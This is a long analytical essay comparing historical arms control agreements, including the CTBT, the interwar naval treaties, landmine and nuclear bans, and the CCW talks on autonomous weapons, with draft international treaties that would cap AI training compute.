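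The moratorium also suits the United States, which has conducted about half of all nuclear tests and has the most test data. The experts interviewed in Losey (2025), *Experts*, say that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and could catch up.

President Trump nevertheless announced in late 2025 that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), a podcast on arms control, called the order confusing because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. Some people took the order to mean missile tests. Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first (WTOP News, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

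As of October 2026 neither country had announced a nuclear explosion. On 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, in what it described as an experiment to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The agency used a large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a way of muffling a secret test, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Opponents of a complete ban had raised this method of evasion in 1958.

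### Protection from being bound alone

An entry-into-force clause that names every relevant state lets a government ratify early without risk, because it will not be bound until its rivals are. Without such a clause, each government may wait for the others to ratify first. Britain and France could ratify the CTBT in 1998 knowing that it would not bind them while China and Russia stayed free to test.

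The drawback of requiring more states to ratify a treaty is that each one gains a veto. Suppose that each state has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. A treaty that needs three ratifications then has an 86% chance of entering into force, but one that needs 44 has only about a 10% chance. In practice, states' decisions are linked, which can make entry into force even less likely. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, and Egypt has long pointed to Israel's position outside the NPT. Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's organisation, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together.

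The length of the list is only part of the problem, however. Under Sweden's proposal the treaty would still not be in force, because the United States and China have not ratified it. Australia's rule would have brought it into force long ago, since 148 states had ratified by the end of 2008, but inspectors would still have no right to visit the test sites at Lop Nur and in Nevada. Johnson argues that a treaty already in force puts more pressure on the states outside it, and the American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this. But the chemical industry stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out of that convention, and a test ban carries no similar penalty.

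Requiring only the United States and China to ratify an AI limit before it takes effect would add little risk of deadlock, because if either stayed out, the other would probably not keep to the limit for long. Requiring thirty more states with large data centres to ratify would be much riskier, since any one of them could keep the limit from binding the two that matter most. The Montreal Protocol avoided this risk by requiring ratification by states that together accounted for a set share of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, instead of by named states.

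## Naval limits between the world wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy could own. Battleships were then the most powerful weapons in existence. All five parties had to ratify the treaty before it took effect, so each had a veto, as 44 states do over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. With only five ratifications needed, it entered into force about eighteen months after it was signed. The caps lasted until the end of 1936, though the parties kept competing in smaller ships.

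A more general approach had already failed. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague resolved that it would be "extremely desirable" to restrict military spending, and a second conference in 1907 confirmed the resolution and asked governments to study the question again, but neither set a limit. The Washington talks were more selective. In his opening speech, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes said that President Harding would have liked to invite every country but had chosen the few that "control in the main the armament of the world", and that the time for resolutions had passed (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*).

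### Hughes's offer

On the first day, 12 November 1921, Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan build no capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap ships that he listed by name. He started with 15 American ships under construction, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped in all, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

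The plan froze the three navies at roughly their existing relative strength. Hughes argued that rules for continuing the competition would not work, because each building programme leads to another, so the powers had to stop building altogether.

He also proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each, and Japan to three-fifths as much. He proposed no limit on naval aircraft because navies could easily adapt commercial ones. The final treaty dropped the tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

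The list of ships also changed, because Japan refused to give up the new battleship *Mutsu* and scrapped an older one instead. To keep the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

### The numbers in the treaty

The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these totals:

| Party | Capital ships, tons | Ratio | Aircraft carriers, tons |
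|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre. The treaty's total tonnage limits equalled 15 ships of the maximum size for each of the two largest navies, nine for Japan and five each for France and Italy. That is a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, although some accounts, including the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), give the figure for France and Italy as 1.75.

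The capital-ship totals applied to replacements, so the navies would reach them only as old ships retired. Until then each party could keep the ships that the treaty named. The United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap their other capital ships. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for combat by removing guns, ammunition and other equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. The British government's edition of the treaty (FCDO, 1924) has tables that name the ships to scrap and schedule replacements up to 1942.

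The building pause ran for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, with exceptions for the American and British ships in the *Mutsu* bargain and for some French and Italian replacements. The parties also agreed not to sell warships to other countries, and not to build ships for other countries that exceeded the size limits.

The treaty provided no inspectors. Each party had to tell the others when it started building a replacement ship and give the ship's weight and main dimensions. Weight meant "standard displacement", which counted a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Without this new common definition, each navy could have counted tons differently.

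### Why the powers agreed

All three leading governments wanted to save money. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, and that the navy was the largest item in its budget. Britain was short of money after the war. The United States could afford a naval race, but Hughes doubted that the public would pay for one, so some of the ships he offered to scrap might never have been finished.

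Battleships were also convenient to limit. Very few countries could build them, and construction took years in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. Tonnage was a reasonable measure of fighting power because larger ships could carry bigger guns and thicker armour.

The Americans were secretly reading Japan's diplomatic cables through Herbert Yardley's code-breaking office in New York. Japan was demanding a ratio of 10 to 7 with the United States, but on 28 November Tokyo told its delegates that they could accept 5 to 3 if pressed. Yardley's staff decoded the cable on 2 December, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, and Japan gave way about a week later. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decoded messages "of mixed importance" but agrees that they helped to move Japan to its minimum. Since Tokyo was willing to accept 5 to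 3 to avoid a clash, the decoded cable probably affected the ratio more than whether there was a treaty.

In return, Japan got an agreement that it, the United States and Britain would not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The restriction exempted Hawaii and Singapore but covered the Philippines and Guam, so an American fleet would have had to fight near Japan without a strong base nearby. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that limits would also make the American fleet less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

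Two linked treaties dealt with political disputes in the region. In one, the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect each other's Pacific islands and to confer over disputes. This treaty also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, which had worried American planners because the United States might have had to fight both navies. In the other, nine powers promised to respect China's territory and keep its trade open to all.

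Hughes left the French and Italian totals until later, so the three strongest navies negotiated the main ratio first. France had wanted 350,000 tons, twice what it got. It accepted the lower figure for capital ships but refused to let the ratio apply to other vessels, and it repeated that refusal in a formal declaration when it ratified the treaty.

### The shift to cruisers

France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines. Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against submarines. The Americans could have resolved this only by guaranteeing French security, which they would not do. The conference therefore settled for limiting each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, without limiting how many cruisers a navy could have.

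Competition moved to cruisers, much as AI developers under a compute cap could put more effort into better algorithms. Cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns, but all five navies now built ships at or near the treaty maximum. The treaty was not the only cause. Fanning notes that in 1920, before the conference, the US Navy had considered plans for ten 10,000-ton cruisers because it wanted ships that could cross the Pacific with few bases on the way.

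The treaty did limit each party's total carrier tonnage, but it let each party convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. Hughes's scrapping list included the Japanese ships *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Japan completed both as carriers, and their aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty also defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*, that would not count towards its total.

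In 1927 President Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States wanted a lower total tonnage and the freedom to use it on large cruisers with 8-inch guns. Both sides accepted that their navies should be equal, but they could not agree on what to count. The talks ended after six weeks without a treaty.

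### The London treaty

The same two governments reached agreement three years later. In 1929 the new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, reduced the demand for 70 cruisers to 50 and settled most of the remaining differences with President Hoover before the conference opened in London. The treaty of April 1930 divided cruisers by the size of their guns:

| Party | Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches, tons | Other cruisers, tons |
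|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The Americans got more large cruisers and the British more small ones. The three powers also limited destroyers and submarines and agreed to scrap nine more capital ships between them. Article 1, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in capital-ship building to the end of 1936.

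The Geneva conference failed over a dispute between Britain and the United States, and the later conference succeeded after they had largely resolved it. This supports the claim that leading powers have to settle terms first, although Britain also had a new government by then and the Depression had made savings more urgent.

France and Italy signed parts of the London treaty but did not accept the new limits on smaller ships, because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused. This worried Britain, which had to plan for both navies. The treaty therefore included an "escalator clause", which let any of the three powers bound by the limits exceed them if shipbuilding by an outside country threatened its security. That power had to notify the other two, which could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

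The new limits moved the competition again, this time to light cruisers. Japan designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns so that the ships counted as light cruisers. It built the mountings so that it could later fit 8-inch guns, and did so after the treaties ended. The United States replied with cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

### Broken limits and Japan's exit

Several navies exceeded or stretched the weight limits. The United States converted two battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which weighed about 36,000 tons each although the limit was 33,000. It relied on a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when rebuilding existing ships. Italy's *Zara* class and several Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons.

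The treaty's limit on the number of battleships was much easier to check than its limits on size, because observers could count ships from outside a harbour but had to rely on each navy's own figures for their weight. Most of the ships known to have exceeded the size limits did so by 10 to 20 per cent, which was enough to give a ship better armour but not to change the balance between fleets.

The larger threat to the treaty came from Japanese politics. Fanning describes how the Washington conference split the Japanese navy into supporters and opponents of the treaty. Opponents saw the ratio as a mark of inferior status. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan gained strategically from the limits, but that its naval leaders "wanted an arms race". Prime Minister Hamaguchi pushed the London treaty through over the navy's objections. A nationalist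 shot him in November 1930, and he died of the wound the next year. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the civilian politicians who had supported naval limits lost influence.

The Washington treaty was set to run until 31 December 1936 and would continue after that unless one of the five parties gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Finke mistakenly places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty had been signed less than thirteen years earlier.

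Japan left a second London conference in January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused its demand for an equal maximum for all navies. That March, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that limited the size of ships and guns but not the total size of each navy. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Workers hid even a ship this large behind screens, and the US Navy underestimated its size for most of the war.

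### Whether the race slowed or moved

Fanning writes that the Washington treaty ended the race in capital ships and, at least temporarily, Anglo-American competition, but he also quotes a verdict of the time that the race had merely slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot". He calls the building pause a "sham" because the British and Americans converted some capital ships to carriers instead of scrapping them. This seems too harsh, since the treaty openly allowed conversions, and after Britain began the two battleships it was permitted, none of the three main powers started another until 1937.

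The naval historian John Jordan is more favourable. He argues that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five parties fairly well, according to *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), an article from the Libertarian Institute, an advocacy group. The article adds that people usually call the treaty a failure because the Second World War followed, which is a demanding standard for an agreement about warships. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes a narrower purpose, which was to leave each party enough ships to defend itself while making any attempt to win a war outright too risky. By that standard, the treaty worked for as long as Japan accepted it.

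American naval officers made a different criticism. Captain Dudley Knox argued in 1922 that the United States had given up its ability to defend the Philippines without a matching concession from Japan. He was right about the military effect, but Fanning doubts that Americans would have paid to defend the islands anyway.

Tonnage gives a rough idea of how much competition the treaty eliminated and how much it shifted to cruisers. After the conversions and the *Mutsu* bargain, the United States still gave up 11 unfinished capital ships, which would have weighed about 466,000 tons. The London treaty later allowed it 180,000 tons of large cruisers. Cruisers were also much weaker ships, so they replaced only part of the fighting power that the United States had given up.

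It is harder to say how many of those capital ships the powers would have built without a treaty. Congress might have cancelled some, and Japan was already struggling with the cost. But Japan's parliament had approved a large building programme, and all three countries had spent money on new ships, so a slower race would probably have continued for at least a few years. By the 1930s the treaty was clearly holding back battleship construction. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, and the United States and Japan each started one later that year.

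## Bans without the major powers and consensus talks with them

The naval treaties lasted only as long as the states that owned the battleships wanted limits on them. Most governments that want to restrict a weapon own little of it, and the states that own a lot often refuse. A majority in this position can write a treaty without the main holders, who will not be bound by it, or keep negotiating in a forum where those holders can block the result. Governments have tried both, sometimes over the same weapon.

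| Ban | Adopted | In force | Parties in late 2026 | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | 1999 | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | 2010 | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | 2021 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states, all NATO members |

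### Landmines

The landmine ban came out of frustration with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects. Its parties make decisions by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed to tighter rules on mines but not to a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of sympathetic governments in Ottawa by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated.

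Austria wrote the first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty, and states settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before some duties applied. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked agreement until it got both, but the other delegations refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States did not.

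Parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land, though the other parties can extend the ten-year deadline. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once made these weapons, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to.

Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million mines, while outside researchers had earlier estimated 110 million. The United States has not laid anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, except for a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 the Obama administration promised not to use them outside Korea, which it said would bring its policy everywhere else into line with the treaty.

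The treaty probably explains only part of this. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, four years before the Ottawa conference, and China had to meet the stricter CCW rules, which may have made many of its older mines unlawful to use. Obama's promise is the best evidence for the treaty's influence, because his government used the treaty as its standard. But the promise was easy to reverse. President Trump dropped it in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine, a party to the ban. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine since 2022.

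Russia's conduct then drove some members out of the treaty, though most have stayed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia, which is outside the treaty, was free to use. Ukraine could not leave, because a party that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several parties objected that the treaty does not allow this.

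### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and many of these don't explode until someone picks them up. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing states to Oslo three months later, and 107 of them adopted a treaty banning the weapons in Dublin in May 2008. The treaty's parties have since destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, which held about 179 million bomblets. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016 and blamed both the political climate and falling orders.

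As with landmines, the treaty had the least effect on non-members during a major war. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty.

In 2011 the United States and other large holders of cluster munitions supported a CCW protocol to ban those made before 1980. About 50 states blocked it because they thought it would legitimise the newer ones. This time the consensus rule worked against the major powers. The states that had written the stronger ban protected it, but gave up a weak limit that would have applied to most of the world's stock.

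### The nuclear ban

Supporters of a nuclear ban followed the landmine campaign's example. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. In October 2016 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open negotiations. The Assembly decides by majority, so the nuclear-armed states could not stop the talks, and they stayed away. States negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in about four weeks and adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

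The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, holding, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, as well as hosting another state's weapons. A nuclear-armed state can disarm and then join, or join first and agree to a plan with deadlines for verified elimination. The negotiators left the choice of a body to verify disarmament until later, which is one reason they could finish so quickly.

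Supporters argue that a ban may stigmatize nuclear weapons and make them harder to defend in public, noting that states banned biological and chemical weapons before eliminating them. They also expect a ban to put pressure on banks that finance weapon makers and on governments that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Finally, they argue that the treaty clarifies the law, at least for its parties. In 1996, the International Court of Justice had left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

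The United States, Britain and France said on the day the ban was adopted that they would never join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years and that the ban would not remove a single weapon. They also deny that the ban can create customary law that binds them. Another weakness in the supporters' argument about stigma is that public pressure works mostly on democracies. A government that yielded to it would be disarming while Russia and China did not.

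The nuclear states have been right about the warheads so far, since no state has given one up because of the nuclear ban treaty. None of the treaty's parties had any to destroy, though some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The landmine ban achieved most of its direct results among its own parties, because many of them owned mines. Very few countries train frontier AI, so a ban on it without the United States and China would be more like the nuclear ban.

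### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a ban on producing these materials for weapons would limit how many more a state could build. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, agreed to negotiate such a ban. Its mandate, drafted by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon, called for a verifiable treaty that applied equally to all states. Members could still debate during the talks whether to include existing stocks.

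More than thirty years later, there is no agreed text. A negotiating committee met briefly in August 1998 and never again. The conference has to approve its programme of work each year, so one objection can stop talks that have already begun. China at first linked the subject to talks on weapons in space, and in 2004 the United States said that nobody could verify such a treaty effectively. Both had dropped these objections by May 2009, when the members adopted a programme that included the negotiations. Pakistan then prevented the conference from carrying it out and has opposed the talks since. Pakistan has less fissile material than India, and a ban on new production would make that gap permanent.

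All five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had therefore accepted negotiations, but a smaller power blocked the talks. Agreement among the leading powers may not be enough in a consensus forum. When India blocked the test ban treaty in the same conference in 1996, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, but the fissile material talks have no finished text to take there. A treaty without Pakistan and India would change little, since the United States, Russia, Britain and France have all announced that they stopped production.

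### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running consensus talks connected with AI concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval once someone has activated them. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that Christof Heyns, a human rights investigator, brought the subject to the UN in 2013. He had warned that such weapons might attack civilians unlawfully. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings on the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

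The CCW was a reasonable place to start. In 1995 its parties had banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies used them widely, and that ban now binds the United States, Russia and China. But the parties last restricted a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines, although in 2003 they agreed on rules for clearing unexploded munitions.

A formal group of government experts succeeded the informal meetings, and by 2019 it had agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. At the review conference of December 2021, many states wanted to negotiate new law. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia, the United States and others resisted and the conference sent the subject back to the experts. The Swiss delegation complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule, and the campaign group Stop Killer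 Robots called the forum a dead end.

In 2023 the parties all agreed to a mandate for the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the experts write provisions without deciding whether they would be binding. Under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, the experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

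The experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons after years of failing to do so. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes them as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The final elements also affirm that the laws of war apply, call for human judgment and control, and cover accountability and ways to reduce risk.

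Reaching consensus required concessions that left some states dissatisfied. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the week after, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on human control and of any mention of ethics. The United States was more satisfied, but said the group had run out of time on some questions, such as when states should review a weapon they have modified.

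*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, describes the November outcome as the latest failure to set guardrails for AI. The talks concern autonomous weapons, some of which use no AI, and have never dealt with limits on the capabilities of AI systems, so the description is accurate only for AI in weapons. Even the strictest treaty under discussion would leave a developer free to train a model of any size, and would apply only if someone made the model part of a weapon.

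### The conference of November 2026

Before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft had grown from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for an instrument. By the middle of the conference, 98 favoured a binding one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

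Any of the CCW's 128 parties could block a mandate, however many others supported it. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. At the conference it led the opposition and stalled from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The United States also hesitated over binding rules, but diplomats said its delegation, unlike Russia's, was looking for a text everyone could accept.

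The positions of other military powers are less clear. Antena 3 lists NATO members, China and Iran as supporting or open to a new protocol, but also reports that Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of these governments might have negotiated an instrument if it did not have to be binding. France had said in September that it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one that all could accept.

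The talks ended early on Saturday, 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties chose a weaker verb, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and other reports give as "elaborate". Under the new mandate, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). They must again work by consensus, so a state that opposes binding rules can block a recommendation in favour of them.

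The consensus rule also gave states power over procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, without a general debate, because its president had taken the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short. At the November 2026 review conference, procedural disputes stopped the parties from reviewing how the convention was working, which was the conference's purpose. The conference also shut several non-member states out of negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest.

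Thöni called the outcome an achievement after more than a decade of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, agreed, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She stressed that the way to such a treaty was "still open". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told CNA that governments were "pushing the can down the road" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

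The mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But the main disagreement, over whether the rules should be legally binding, has not changed since 2021.

Supporters could now leave the forum, as they did over landmines. Anews notes that Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as an alternative before the conference began. Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, though the parties would probably keep their habit of deciding by consensus there. Some supporters of negotiations want to stay. South Africa warned in September against moving the subject elsewhere, because the CCW brings together states with different military capabilities and security interests.

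A separate treaty would also start from a weaker position than the landmine ban did. By 1997 many armies thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas Russia, the United States and others are still investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Stigma would therefore have to overcome growing military interest in them.

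## Draft treaties that would cap AI development

Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI capability. The most detailed is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft treaty's fifteen articles would stop large-scale training for as long as the danger lasts, possibly decades. A 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil would also ban models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would pause a model only if auditors judged its risks unacceptable.

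The MIRI draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not tell whether a model met this definition until it was too late, so the ban alone would be only a general duty. To make it a binding limit, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's compute limits for training without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove only how much compute the training used.

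### A council of two

The draft gives control to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council decides unanimously and may admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under the council tracks chips, reviews research and proposes new thresholds, and either council member can veto its decisions. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

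An amendment takes effect once the council agrees to it, and the other parties can only make recommendations. A government that joined would therefore allow Washington and Beijing to rewrite its obligations without its consent. In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI presents it as a bilateral agreement for others to join later, and accepts that the council may never grow beyond two members. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join anyway, attracted by access to AI chips and pressed by sanctions if necessary. The NPT made a similar offer, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

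Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign such a treaty, because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### What developers could still train

| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
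|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

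The last rule covers existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. They had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them, so anyone could hold a copy. Governments cannot recall the published models, but they can stop anyone from improving them with large amounts of further training.

The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is so low that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach it in about a week. MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. An American university could therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval to run a fairly modest experiment.

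The ban's threshold is also below the amount of compute that leading developers already use for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but does not ban training them.

The 2023 draft bans models above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires developers of models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits. But it defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading they could argue that most of their operations do not count. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

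| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and Wasil | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large upgrades of older models, and research that makes training more efficient | Building, owning or using models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and human-level AI at any level of compute | Models above a compute threshold, with no figure yet, if audits find unacceptable risk |
| Necessary members | United States and China; no entry-into-force clause | Any two states | United States and China |
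| Who decides | United States and China, unanimously | A yearly conference of all parties reviews the limits; later, an agency that the parties still have to negotiate sets them | National AI safety institutes |
| How it ends | No end date; withdrawal on 12 months' notice, with surrender or disabling of AI chips | The agency may lift the cap if it has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely; withdrawal on six months' notice | No exit clause; each pause depends on an audit |

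The 2023 draft treaty could enter into force between two states even if neither trains large models. Verification would depend on a future agency, and the parties promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith.

The conditional treaty would restrict developers less, since they could continue until they failed an audit. But it relies on tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The most thorough tests also require access to a developer's secrets, and a government might grant that access only to its own institute. China would then have to trust an American verdict on American models, and vice versa.

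### Why the drafts count compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and testing it afterwards may come too late. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run in advance, and inspectors can count chips. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, although this may not always hold.

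Finke thinks a treaty could in principle ban AI systems from having specific abilities, such as copying themselves without human help or carrying out serious cyberattacks. Such a ban would target the danger directly, so states might never need to relax it. But nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that developers could not get around, and states would disagree about which ones are too valuable to give up.

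A cap on new training does not reduce the capability that already exists. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running models of any size that they had trained before the treaty. States could reduce existing capability by requiring owners to delete the largest models, much as the naval powers scrapped battleships. The 2023 draft would do this by banning their possession and use, though it could not eliminate every copy of a model whose weights are public.

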